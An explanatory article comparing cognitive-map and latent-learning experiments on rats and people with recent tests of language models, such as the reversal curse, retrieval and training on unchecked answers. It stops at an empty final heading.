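# Cognitive map tests for language models adapted from animal and human experiments

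## What a cognitive map is and how behaviour could reveal one

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how the places or items in an environment connect. An animal, person or machine that has one can use it to reach goals and follow routes it was not trained on. The American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term in 1948 to explain how rats behaved in mazes. Since 2023, researchers have rewritten some of the maze experiments as text and given them to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most of these tests, old and new, measure only the subject's behaviour, which makes them harder to interpret than they seem.

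In an imaginary maze, three corridors leave a start box, S. One runs 4 metres north to a junction, A, where a right turn leads 3 metres east to a food box, G. Another runs 6 metres east to a junction, B, from which a 5-metre diagonal corridor leads back to G. The third runs west to a junction, C, then winds round the outside of the maze to G, a total of 23 metres from S. On the first day, a rat explores every corridor but turns round whenever it reaches B or C, so it never follows either of the longer routes from end to end. For the next two weeks, the experimenter puts food in G, and the rat learns to run from S through A to G without a mistake. What has it learned?

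### Routes, graphs and layouts

The rat must have learned at least a route. Warren (2019), in *Non Euclidean navigation*, a review of how animals and people find their way, describes route knowledge as a sequence of places with an action attached to each. Here the sequence is to go north at S and turn right at A, which is enough to collect the food every day. But if the experimenter shuts a door between A and G, the sequence gives the rat no other way to reach G, because it doesn't include B and C.

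A graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), holds more information. The graph of this maze has five nodes and six links. A rat that has stored it can respond to the shut door by combining S–B and B–G, which it walked on separate occasions, into a route it has never run. Warren's example is the map of the London Underground, which lets passengers combine lines in new ways although its geography is badly distorted. A bare graph, called a topological graph, gives the rat no reason to prefer B to C, since both routes have two links. Warren calls a graph with rough path lengths on its links and rough angles at its junctions a labelled graph. The lengths let the rat choose the 11-metre route through B over the 23-metre route through C.

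The last grade is a layout, or Euclidean map, which gives every place a position in a single coordinate system. If S is the origin, G lies 3 metres east and 4 metres north of it, so G is 5 metres away, about 37 degrees east of north. If an experimenter removes the walls, a rat with a layout can walk straight to G over ground it has never crossed.

A labelled graph can come close to the same answer, because the rat can add up the corridors, going 4 metres north and then 3 metres east. The graph and a single coordinate system differ when a measurement is wrong. Suppose the rat overestimates the corridor from S to B and stores it as 8 metres. Adding up the corridors through B now puts G about 51 degrees east of north, while the route through A still gives 37 degrees. A labelled graph can contain both answers, whereas a single coordinate system allows only one position for G.

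Warren describes an experiment in which participants explored a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and then had to walk from one object to another by the shortest path. The experimenters blocked that path on 40% of the trials. Participants finished just over half of all trials in time. When they succeeded, they took a path they had never walked before on 63% of the open trials and 90% of the blocked ones. They therefore knew more than a set of routes. The open trials are perhaps the stronger evidence for this, since no barrier forced anyone off a familiar path. Participants also knew something about path lengths. When two paths had the same number of links, they took the shorter one on 63% of successful trials and the longer one on 22%.

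Warren and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, tested whether people learn a labelled graph or a layout by having them learn a maze that no consistent flat map could fit. Two invisible portals moved the walker to another part of the maze and turned the surroundings by 90 degrees. Later the walls vanished and participants tried to walk straight to a remembered object. They report that people who had learned an ordinary version of the maze erred by 4.4 degrees on average in the critical cases. Those who had learned the version with portals, none of whom had noticed anything odd, erred by 37.4 degrees, close to the 45 degrees expected of someone who only adds up corridors.

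Warren concludes that people have labelled graphs and that the layout is largely an illusion. Peer, Brunec and colleagues (2021), in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, are less sure. They accept that people can navigate with a representation that breaks the rules of geometry, but point out that someone in an impossible maze may blame the confusion on a lapse of attention. They also cite brain scans of people finding their way through London's Soho, in which activity in one part of the hippocampus tracked straight-line distance to the goal and activity in another tracked distance along the streets. They think the same person can hold both a map and a graph, and that a grid of streets with visible landmarks favours the map while a building full of corridors favours the graph.

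Because of this disagreement, researchers use "cognitive map" in two senses. Both Warren and Peer et al. reserve the term for the layout and call the network a "cognitive graph". Tolman's successors in other fields mostly use a wider sense, in which a graph is also a cognitive map because it supports untrained routes and goals. A memorised route is not a cognitive map in either sense.

### The stimulus-response view and the logic of the tests

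Tolman's opponents held the stimulus-response view, that learning forms links between stimuli and responses and that reward strengthens these links. On this view, the sight of the start box triggers a run north, the sight of junction A triggers a right turn, and two weeks of food have made both links strong. The rat needs only this route. Tolman called such a route a "strip map" and contrasted it with a "comprehensive map" of the surroundings.

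Both sides predict the same behaviour on the trained run from S to G, so repeating it can't show which is right. To tell them apart, an experimenter can let the subject learn, change one thing, and see whether its behaviour adjusts before any retraining. In the imaginary maze, the experimenter could shut the door between A and G (a detour test), open a new corridor straight from S to G (a shortcut test) or move the food to B. A rat with only stimulus-response links should keep running north in every case. It would also learn the new arrangement with enough further trials, so only the first few choices count. Tolman's rats seemed to pass several tests of this kind, and psychologists have argued ever since about what their success meant.

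One reason for the argument is that a subject can adjust without a map. If the rat can see or smell the food, it can walk towards it. Warren reports an experiment in which people learned the way from a home position to each of two coloured poles, then tried to walk directly from one pole to the other. On a bare virtual plain, they missed the target by 47% of the straight-line distance. With a cluster of seven coloured poles around the target, the error fell to 3%. But when the experimenters secretly shifted the cluster by 9 degrees, the walkers followed it, which showed that they were steering by the poles they could see.

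Failure is also ambiguous, because a rat that is not hungry or has a strong habit may run north regardless of what it knows about B.

### States, transitions, rewards and policies

Researchers who compare animals with machines usually describe these tests in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent learns from reward. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines these terms formally. A state is a situation the agent can be in, which here means one of the five places. An action is something the agent can do there, such as going north. The transition probability T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and it is always 0 or 1 in a maze with fixed walls. The reward R(s) is what the agent can expect to get in state s. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes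 action a in state s. Of these, an observer of behaviour sees only the policy directly.

The agent's aim is a policy with high value, where value means expected future reward with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …]

s₁ is the next state, s₂ is the one after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If food at G is worth 1, each trial ends at G, and γ is 0.9, then A has a value of 1 and S has a value of 0.9 under the trained policy.

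In these terms, a detour or shortcut test changes a transition, moving the food changes rewards, and the question is whether the policy changes too. Carvalho and colleagues explain that an agent with stored transitions can correct one entry when a door shuts and then work out a new route from the rest. An agent that has stored only values has a harder time, because each value summarises many future steps. The 0.9 at S depends on a door that is not visible from S, and the agent lowers it only after meeting the shut door and lowering the value of A.

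### Maps of things that are not places

None of these definitions requires a state to be a place. In *What is a cognitive map?*, Behrens, Muller and colleagues (2018) note that Tolman meant the idea to cover all kinds of behaviour. In neuroscience it has most influenced the study of space, and they suggest this may be because a literal "map" gives clear predictions about what brain cells should do. Place cells, in the hippocampus, usually fire only when the animal is at one location. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations that form a regular triangular lattice. Similar activity appears in tasks without movement through space, such as when a rodent holds down a lever while a tone rises in pitch, or when a person watches a cartoon bird whose neck and legs change length.

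The difference between graph and layout also applies to such cases. Peer and colleagues give the example of a group of people. A map-like layout would place them along continuous scales of personality, while a graph would connect those who know each other.

Recent work on language models uses the term in this wide sense. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested models on family trees, orderings such as who is older than whom, and other sets of relations. A reader told that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol can infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother. This inference has the same form as joining S–B to B–G. But it joins only two links, so making it doesn't show that a subject could find its way round a building.

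### What a language model learns, and where

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In ordinary use after training, the text a user types, called the prompt, affects the model's temporary internal activity but does not change its weights.

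A model's answer can therefore draw on two sources, its weights and its prompt. A model that gives directions between two stations in Paris may be using its weights, since the Paris metro appears often in its training text. A model that answers a question about the maze above can get the corridors only from the prompt, which researchers call in-context information. To separate the two sources, experimenters often use invented names. Qin and colleagues replaced ordinary first names with random strings of three letters, and models above roughly ten billion weights still inferred the unstated relationships. The separation is never complete, because the model still relies on its weights to know what a word like "grandmother" means.

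This changes the experiment in two ways. The rat had to build its graph by walking, whereas the experimenter can list the six corridors for the model. "Before any retraining" also means something different, because the model's weights never change during the test and the shut door is described in another sentence of the prompt.

Many current models also write reasoning tokens, which are intermediate text before the final answer. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so the model can build on steps it has already written down. A model that must answer in one word has to work out "east" from the list of corridors while predicting that word. With reasoning tokens, it can first write down the route through A, find in the prompt that the door is shut, and go back to try B. The experimenter then scores the final answer as the model's first choice.

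## Latent learning in rats: mazes explored without reward

The rat in the imaginary maze found food at G every day for two weeks, so its training doesn't show whether it needed the food to learn. An experimenter can find out by first letting the rat explore the maze with no food in it. If the rat learns the way to G during that time, psychologists call the learning latent, because it shows only later, when food gives the rat a reason to go to G. Tolman's 1948 article opened with experiments of this kind, and they are still the usual textbook evidence for cognitive maps.

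### The experiments of 1929 and 1930

Hugh Blodgett, at the University of California, published the first major experiment in 1929. His maze had six T-shaped junctions in a row, each with one arm that led onwards and one that was a blind alley. Doors closed behind the rats so they couldn't retrace their steps. Hungry rats made one run a day, and Blodgett counted the blind alleys they entered.

One group of rats found food in the end box on every run. A second group found the box empty for six days, ate in their home cages about two hours after each run, and first found food in the maze on day 7. A third group first found food there on day 3. Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a critical review of the field, reports that the unrewarded rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they had found food, they almost immediately made as few errors as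 the rats that had found it from the start.

Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions. One group found food every day for 17 days, another never did, and a third found it from day 11. The rats in the third group couldn't know about the food until they reached the end of the maze on day 11, so it could first affect their choices at the junctions on day 12, when their errors fell sharply. Ormrod (2008) points out that these rats equalled and then surpassed the group that had always found food.

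The rats that never found food also improved over the 17 days, "but not by much", according to a textbook caption in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. The learning in the larger experiment was therefore not completely latent.

### Sated rats that pass food and water

Kenneth Spence, who sided with Tolman's opponents, and Ronald Lippitt published a different design in 1940 that changed what the rat needed but not the maze. Their maze was shaped like a Y, with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. The rats ate and drank as much as they wanted before each run, so they needed neither. They ran anyway, perhaps because the experimenters moved them afterwards to a cage with other rats.

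For the test, Spence and Lippitt made each rat either hungry or thirsty. Croake reports that they went against the preference each rat had shown in training, so a rat that had favoured the food arm was now thirsty. The rats chose the correct arm significantly more often than chance. This seems to be good evidence that they had noticed where the food and water were while wanting neither. But when the experimenters swapped hunger and thirst the next day, the rats failed to change arms. A rat that knew what was at the end of each arm should have passed both tests, unless a day of successful runs to one side had already given it a habit.

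Most later experiments with sated rats found latent learning. Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale gave rats 40 runs in a T-shaped maze and found that they chose correctly once hungry or thirsty. Howard Kendler found no latent learning in 12 rats. Irving Maltzman also found none after placing a companion in a cage beyond each end box. His rats may have paid little attention to the food or water, which they pushed aside on their way to the companion.

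Rats did worse when they were thirsty during training and had to notice food they didn't need. Spence and Lippitt found that such rats kept running to the water after becoming hungry. In Edward Walker's 1951 experiment, thirsty rats chose the water side 95% of the time after ten days of training. Walker then removed the water for seven days, until the rats chose each side equally often, before making them hungry. They then chose the food side significantly more often. A strong habit seems to have hidden what Spence and Lippitt's rats knew, although the extra week also gave Walker's rats more encounters with the food.

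Hunger and thirst are also hard to separate. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* notes that rats deprived of water eat less, and rats deprived of food drink less. Making a rat thirsty may therefore make it somewhat hungry too, and the rat can't reliably choose the correct arm if the two states feel alike.

In 1951, Donald Thistlethwaite published a review that sorted the experiments into four types. Croake uses the same four types and lists the publications for and against latent learning under each:

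| What the rats did before the test | For | Against |
|---|---:|---:|
| Made repeated runs through a maze without food, or almost without it | 6 | 2 |
| Mostly explored freely, without food | 9 | 2 |
| Passed food or water while sated | 6 | 2 |
| Passed food or water while hungry or thirsty | 6 | 11 |

These counts are rough. Croake lists one experiment on free exploration as positive although its result was not statistically significant. Croake also explains most of the failures after the fact, for example by suggesting that Kendler would have succeeded with wet mash instead of dry biscuits. These explanations may be right, but they need to be tested. Still, the table shows that latent learning is fairly reliable when rats are just allowed to explore a maze, but unreliable when a strong need directs them toward something else.

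### From fewer errors to a map

The case for a cognitive map then runs as follows:

1. The rats' errors dropped after one reward, so they already knew the layout.
2. They had learned it without reward.
3. Learning therefore doesn't need reward.
4. The rats therefore had a cognitive map.

The opening claim goes beyond the evidence. A rat can run Tolman and Honzik's maze perfectly with only route knowledge, meaning the correct turn at each of fourteen junctions.

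Stimulus-response theorists could also explain the sudden drop. Clark Hull, Tolman's chief rival, distinguished the strength of a habit from the tendency to act on it. Croake reports that the latent learning experiments led Hull to add a factor for incentive, K. In simplified form:

E = H × D × K

Here H is the strength of the habit, D is the strength of a drive such as hunger, and E is the resulting tendency to respond. Suppose that, after several runs without food, H is 0.3 for the correct turn at a junction and 0.2 for the turn into the blind alley. If D and K are both 1, E is only 0.1 higher for the correct turn. If this difference varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5, the rat will enter the blind alley about 42% of the time. If the rat then finds food and K rises to 10, the average difference becomes 1, and the rat will enter the alley about 2% of the time.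 These numbers are invented, but they show how errors could fall sharply from one day to the next without the rat learning anything new about the maze.

Meehl and MacCorquodale proposed a similar mechanism. Once the rat has eaten in the end box, the sight of the maze arouses an extra drive for food, which multiplies any small preference the rat already has for the correct turns. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen (1957) considered this the best of the stimulus-response explanations.

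Both explanations require such a preference before the food arrives. In *A Reply to Professor Guthrie* (1938), addressed to the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, Tolman objected that latent learning occurs even when rats don't make the correct responses appreciably more often. Blodgett's results support Tolman, since the rats entered as many blind alleys on day 7 as on day 1. But a preference as weak as the one in the example, 42% against 50%, would be hard to detect in a small group, and Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats did improve. Philip Jensen adds that unfed rats also improved in a later repetition of Blodgett's experiment, and that rats can begin to avoid blind alleys within fifteen minutes.

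### Whether the maze was really without reward

If the rats formed weak habits before they found food, Hull still had to explain what rewarded them. One possibility is removal from the maze. In Blodgett's design, the experimenter ended every run by lifting the rat out of the end box, and a meal followed in the home cage. If rats dislike being in a maze, reaching the end box could be rewarding because their discomfort stops there.

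Escaping from blind alleys may also have rewarded the rats. In 1951, MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze that contained no food or water. After two days, the rats were already avoiding the blind alleys. MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that getting out of a dead end had been enough of a reward for the rats to learn this.

Experiments with free exploration can deal with the first of these objections. Claude Buxton put rats into a maze of twelve T-shaped units for three nights, placing them in the maze and taking them out at various points so that the end box had no special connection with leaving the maze. Buxton then made the rats hungry, let them eat a few mouthfuls in the end box, and moved them to the start. They found their way back to the end box better than rats that had not explored the maze earlier.

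John Seward's 1949 experiment is even easier to interpret because the maze had one junction, so the result depended on a single choice. For 30 minutes a day over three days, rats explored a T-shaped maze with a different box at the end of each arm. On the fourth day, they explored for another three minutes and waited elsewhere for about 25 minutes. Seward next placed each rat directly in one of the boxes, where it found food. When the rats were then put at the start of the maze, most took the arm that led to the food. Rats that had not explored the maze did no better than chance.

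In Seward's design, the rats had received no food for either turn before the test, and any relief at leaving the maze should have applied equally to both arms. Avoiding a blind alley can't explain the choice either. Croake regards free exploration experiments as the most informative for the dispute about reward, and they do show that rats can learn where a corridor leads without getting food for it.

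It is harder to say whether the rats learned the maze without any reward. A defender of Hull can always suggest that seeing something new is mildly rewarding. But if any event in a maze can count as a reward, the claim that learning needs reward no longer predicts anything.

### Learning without reward and without a map

Even if rats can learn without reward, they haven't necessarily learned a map. Some of Tolman's opponents also thought that reward was unnecessary. Philip Jensen tested one such view, elicitation theory, which holds that an animal can link two events simply because they occur close together. According to this theory, rats get stuck in blind alleys, tire of the sights and smells there, and come to avoid those alleys. The theory also says that they form approach responses to the correct path, which quickly link together when food appears.

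Philip Jensen ran three experiments with a total of 77 rats. In the first, one group explored an ordinary maze with blind alleys for six hours over two days, while a control group stayed in a smaller maze. After food appeared, the explorers did significantly better than the controls over 16 test runs. In another experiment, blocks kept the rats on the correct path during exploration, so they never entered a blind alley, and exploration gave them no advantage. Exploration also gave no advantage in a maze of connected hexagons, which had no blind alleys and many possible routes to the food.

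The hexagon result fits Tolman's theory least well. A rat with a map of the hexagons should have found a shorter route to the food than a rat new to the maze, but the rats that had explored it did no better and may have done slightly worse at first. This suggests that in a standard maze, much of the benefit of exploration comes from learning which alleys to avoid. But it is a null result from a modest number of animals, so it can't show that rats never form maps.

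Seward's rats are harder to explain this way, because they seem to have combined two facts, which box contained food and which arm led to it. Tolman and Henry Gleitman reported a similar result. Their rats had found food equally often in both end boxes of a maze. The experimenters then moved the boxes to another room and gave each rat food in one and an electric shock in the other. Back in the maze, 22 of the 25 rats chose the arm that led away from the box where they had been shocked.

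However, this inference combines only two links, and it was fragile. The rats chose at chance when Seward swapped the boxes during exploration or covered the maze with cloth to hide the surroundings.

### How the textbooks and Tolman understood the result

Introductory textbooks have usually presented latent learning as direct evidence of a cognitive map. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006), Robert Jensen examined 48 of these textbooks published from 1948 to 2004, including 21 since 1999. Persistent errors included the claims that the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories couldn't account for the results, and that a cognitive map was therefore the only explanation. The books also typically took the map's validity for granted.

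Such claims are still easy to find. A caption in another textbook from Macmillan describes Tolman and Honzik's results and adds, "They had learned a cognitive map of the maze". Lumen Learning's online lesson *Other Types of Learning* repeats the claim that Tolman showed learning without reinforcement and mentions none of these objections.

Tolman may have meant something weaker by "cognitive map" than textbooks suppose. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman never abandoned behaviourism, the view that psychology should explain observable behaviour without claiming to describe real mental states. On this reading, a cognitive map was a device that helped the psychologist predict what a rat would do. Delmore points out that Tolman hardly mentioned maps in the twelve years after the 1948 article, and that in 1959 he still described concepts such as beliefs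 and representations as "merely an aid to thinking". In 1949, Tolman drew a diagram labelled "Cognitive Map" that was unrelated to navigation and depicted a person's sexual frustration turning into aggression towards outsiders.

Tolman did write of something like a field map forming in the rat's brain, which is a difficulty for Delmore. Delmore takes this as loose imagery from the diagrams Tolman had been drawing since the 1930s. In 1954, Meehl and MacCorquodale similarly thought the map was a metaphor that covered gaps in Tolman's own theory, though they accepted that the experiments were a problem for stimulus-response theorists.

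Tolman's beliefs affect how much the experiments can prove, though they don't settle what rats have in their heads. If "the rat has a map" only summarises flexible behaviour, latent learning is an example of that behaviour. Most researchers today use the phrase to mean a stored representation, for which latent learning is weaker evidence. Delmore thinks that none of the experiments in the 1948 article requires such a representation, including the sunburst maze, which tests whether rats can take shortcuts.

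### What one reward can and cannot reveal

Latent learning is evidence against one very simple model of how rats learn, in which an agent stores only the values of places and raises a junction's value only after finding that the next place is worth more. In Tolman and Honzik's maze, such an agent would raise only the last junction's value after finding food on day 11. The increase would reach the junction before it on day 12 and, with one run a day, would take about two weeks to reach the first junction. The rats' errors dropped in a day, so the rats had probably stored something useful about the earlier junctions before they found any food.

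What the rats learned without reward could still be a chain of turns, or a set of weak habits that incentive later strengthened. In the experiments of 1929 and 1930, the correct route after the food appeared was the one the rats had been walking since the first day. The experimenters didn't block that route or open a better one, so the rats never needed to know any other.

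## Latent learning in language models

Tolman and Honzik withheld the food reward from one group of rats until day 11. Researchers testing language models have to withhold something other than food. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) train models on information that becomes useful only in a later task. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) withhold the reward by training models for a time on their own answers without checking whether those answers are right. The two studies share little apart from the term "latent learning", and only the work of Lampinen and colleagues comes close to the rat experiment.

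### Facts that work in one direction

A language model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't say who or what B is. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in a 2024 paper. Lampinen and colleagues treat it as a failure of latent learning, because the sentence contains the answer to a question the model wasn't trained to answer.

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?" Lampinen and colleagues predict how it will do in four conditions:

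| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Latent: who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The three easy conditions serve as controls. A model that passes them has stored the fact and can reverse a fact given in its prompt. If it still fails the latent question when the prompt doesn't include the sentence, it can't combine the two to reverse the fact from memory.

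To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch. One set of training documents described 1,000 invented entities and 20 kinds of relation between them. The models saw 20,000 facts in the forward direction and 19,800 of them in reverse as well, which gave them many examples of how a reversal works. They scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals.

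Another dataset contained 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 input symbols to symbols from a larger set. The models read every codebook's full definition and many encoded messages, but for some codebooks the messages never used certain symbols. Afterwards, the models could recite these codebooks' definitions and encode the unused symbols when the definition was in the prompt. Without it, they again scored close to zero on those symbols.

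Models did fairly well on unstated facts in a third set of documents, about categories and their properties, when similar facts suggested the answer. For example, a model can guess that eagles have wings if most of the other birds in its training documents have them. Scores fell when the experimenters made such guessing harder.

### Objects passed on the way to other goals

Lampinen and colleagues also built a maze task inspired by Tolman's rat experiments. Each maze was a grid of small rooms joined by doors and containing 20 objects. The agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it. In training, 15 of the objects served as goals. The agent often passed the other five, which differed from maze to maze, but never had to go to them.

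One version used reinforcement learning from images, with 3,072 mazes. The other, which was closer to language modelling, presented 100 mazes as text characters, and the agent learned to imitate the best routes by predicting the next token. In both versions, training also made the agent reproduce what it saw, so it couldn't ignore the five objects.

The agents could find the 15 trained objects from new starting points, but they did much worse when told to go to one of the other five. They still reached some of those five, partly because an agent wandering around a maze will sometimes come across the right object.

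Lampinen and colleagues see the lack of latent learning as a key gap between natural and artificial intelligence. They cite sated rats that passed food or water in a maze and later, when hungry or thirsty, ran straight to it. But the agents they tested always had another goal, which makes them more like the thirsty rats that passed food on the way to water and often failed the later test. A fairer comparison would use an agent that first explored the maze without a goal, as Seward's rats did.

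### Giving the model its past back

If models can use a fact when it is in the prompt but not when it is only in their weights, one remedy is to put the fact back in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to episodic memory, the ability to recall a particular past event. In animals, episodic memory depends on the hippocampus, and damage to the hippocampus has impaired latent learning in some rat experiments but not others.

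The experimenters used "oracle" retrieval, meaning that they chose which documents the model retrieved. They added at least one relevant training document to the prompt, usually with some irrelevant ones. With this help, the models did very well on the missing reversals and the unused code symbols. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help. The models also needed practice at using a prompt in this way. When no training document showed a fact and its reverse together, retrieval raised accuracy on the missing reversals only to about 12%.

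Retrieval helped in the mazes too, but the agents reached the five untrained objects far less often than the trained ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that planning a long series of moves from a memory is harder than looking up a single fact.

Even the improvement is weak evidence of a map, at least in the text version. In that version, the experimenters retrieved only past runs through the same maze that included the object and began at or near the agent's current position. An agent could copy such a run until the object came into view, which requires only route knowledge.

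### Other repairs to the reversal curse

Ordinary training on "A is B" has the model predict B from A but never A from B. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that sometimes hide A and have the model fill it in. On facts about fictional celebrities, ordinary training gave almost no correct reversals, while one method that hides A got 86.4% of reversals right and another, with a different model, got 45.0%. Both fell to zero when training never hid A.

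This fixes the behaviour, but the reverse fact is no longer latent, because the models are now trained to produce it. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse and found that the two stayed far apart. They think the models had stored two separate entries. In the imaginary maze, this would be like learning the corridor from S to B and the corridor from B to S as two different corridors. Their tests could detect only simple (linear) connections between the entries, so a more complicated one may exist.

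Reasoning tokens are another remedy. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts and then taught it to write out what it remembered before answering. When the answer required combining two facts, it did about as well as a model that had all the training documents in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts that it had not practised on.

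Pure reversals improved much less. In one successful example, the question gave a description and asked for a name. The model recalled a series of names and the description that belonged to each, then compared each description with the question. This replaced one backward question with several forward ones, but it works only if the model recalls both the right name and its correct description. Accuracy stayed well below that of a model with the documents in its prompt.

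### Exploration that stays in the prompt

All these failures concern information in the weights. When the same information is in the prompt, latent learning looks almost trivial, because the model can go back to the record of its exploration once it knows the goal. A rat has no such record, so it must have stored something about the food box while it was there.

A model that explores for itself still has to collect the right information. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed models in three text worlds involving household objects, science experiments and crafting. The models had up to 100 steps to gather useful information, with no other task, and then summarised what they had found. A small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks in the same worlds with and without these summaries.

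Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the items on the experimenters' checklists, and its notes raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1 discovered 49.3%, and its notes added 2.0 points. The open models, which had at most 8 billion weights, discovered between 13% and 31%, and their notes made performance slightly worse.

Like the rat studies, this experiment compares subjects with and without earlier exploration. But the model that explored was usually not the model that was tested, so the result depends on how well one model can brief another. Claude's notes may also have included good general advice that it could have given without exploring. Testing models with notes from a different world would have been a useful control.

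### Training on unchecked answers

Xiong and colleagues use "latent learning" for something else. They start from a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a question, and each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The method then calculates an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

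If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

If every reward is the same, every advantage is zero, and the group "contributes no advantage signal" (*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, 2026). Simply removing the rewards would therefore teach the model nothing. Xiong and colleagues instead set every advantage to 1, so training treats every answer as good. They still limit how much any token can gain from one batch of answers and penalize the model for moving too far from the original. They then switch to ordinary rewarded training.

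The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. The model names include the approximate number of weights in billions.

| Model | At the start | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
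| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Xiong and colleagues also trained two models to operate computer and phone screens. On ScreenSpot, a test of finding the right item on a screen, the unrewarded phase raised the 3B model from 62.2% to 71.8% but lowered the 7B model from 78.4% to 77.3%. Adding rewards afterwards raised their scores to 79.7% and 85.5%, compared with 79.5% and 83.7% for rewarded training alone.

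They argue that unrewarded training lets a model organise what it knows without the bias that rewards introduce. Their argument is supported by the pattern's appearance in two families of models and two kinds of task, and by its resemblance to Tolman and Honzik's result, in which the rats that began receiving food late in the experiment eventually did best. They acknowledge that they tested only one training method and no model above 8 billion parameters.

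### Is this latent learning?

The final advantage over rewarded training is small, under one point for three of the six mathematics models. Llama 3B gained 0.4 points on average, about as much as one more correct answer on the 40-question AMC23 benchmark would add. It did worse on three of the larger benchmarks.

The table also shows each model at its best checkpoint, the saved version with the highest average on the test benchmarks. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes small differences hard to trust. Xiong and colleagues list 500 steps for each kind of mathematics training, so the models that went through both phases seem to have trained for twice as long.

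The gains from the unrewarded phase alone are often much larger and need an explanation. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that this phase can't reduce expected performance, but it assumes that wherever the model has moved away from its original version, it has moved towards better tokens. At the start the two versions are identical, so the proof's formula leaves the model unchanged. The proof therefore doesn't explain how improvement begins or why later changes would go in the right direction.

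The phase may also contain a hidden reward. In the training formula, each answer's contribution is divided by its length, |o|. With every advantage set to 1, the first update on a new batch moves the weights, on average, in the direction

E[(1/|o|) ∇log π(o)] = ∇E[1/|o|]

Here π(o) is the probability of an answer, and ∇ is the direction in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. A reward of 1/|o|, which is larger for shorter answers, would produce the same update. The proof omits the division by length as unimportant. But a model that often ran past the limit of 3,072 tokens could score much better just by learning to stop. Xiong and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so we can't tell whether this happened. The rats may similarly have found it rewarding to get out of the maze.

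The starting scores also look too low. Llama 8B began at 9.4%, about half the score of the smaller Llama 3B, which suggests a problem with format more than with mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a similar problem in Qwen models not yet trained to follow instructions. The official chat format lowered their accuracy, so some of the later improvement may have been a recovery of that lost accuracy.

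No direct replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that reward a model's answers at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, random rewards raised one Qwen model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama models improved little or got worse. The review treats the cause as unsettled, but the Qwen model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from 60% of their text. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports similar gains in a stronger version of Llama and argues that earlier exposure to the benchmark can't explain them.

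Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, replaced the mathematics questions in training with random tokens and assigned rewards at random. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can't learn mathematics from random tokens, so training must have brought out an ability that it already had. The same explanation could apply to Xiong and colleagues' models, although they were trained with a constant advantage of 1 rather than random rewards.

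That would make their result different from latent learning in rats. A rat exploring a maze learns where the corridors lead, whereas a model training on its own unchecked answers gets no new information about whether they work. The model does see new screenshots in the screen tasks, but the training objective doesn't make it predict what a click will do. The improvement was also visible before rewards arrived, whereas in Blodgett's rats it stayed hidden until then. To show latent learning, Xiong and colleagues would need to report how quickly the models improved once rewards began, but they report only the best later scores.

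### What a faithful test would need

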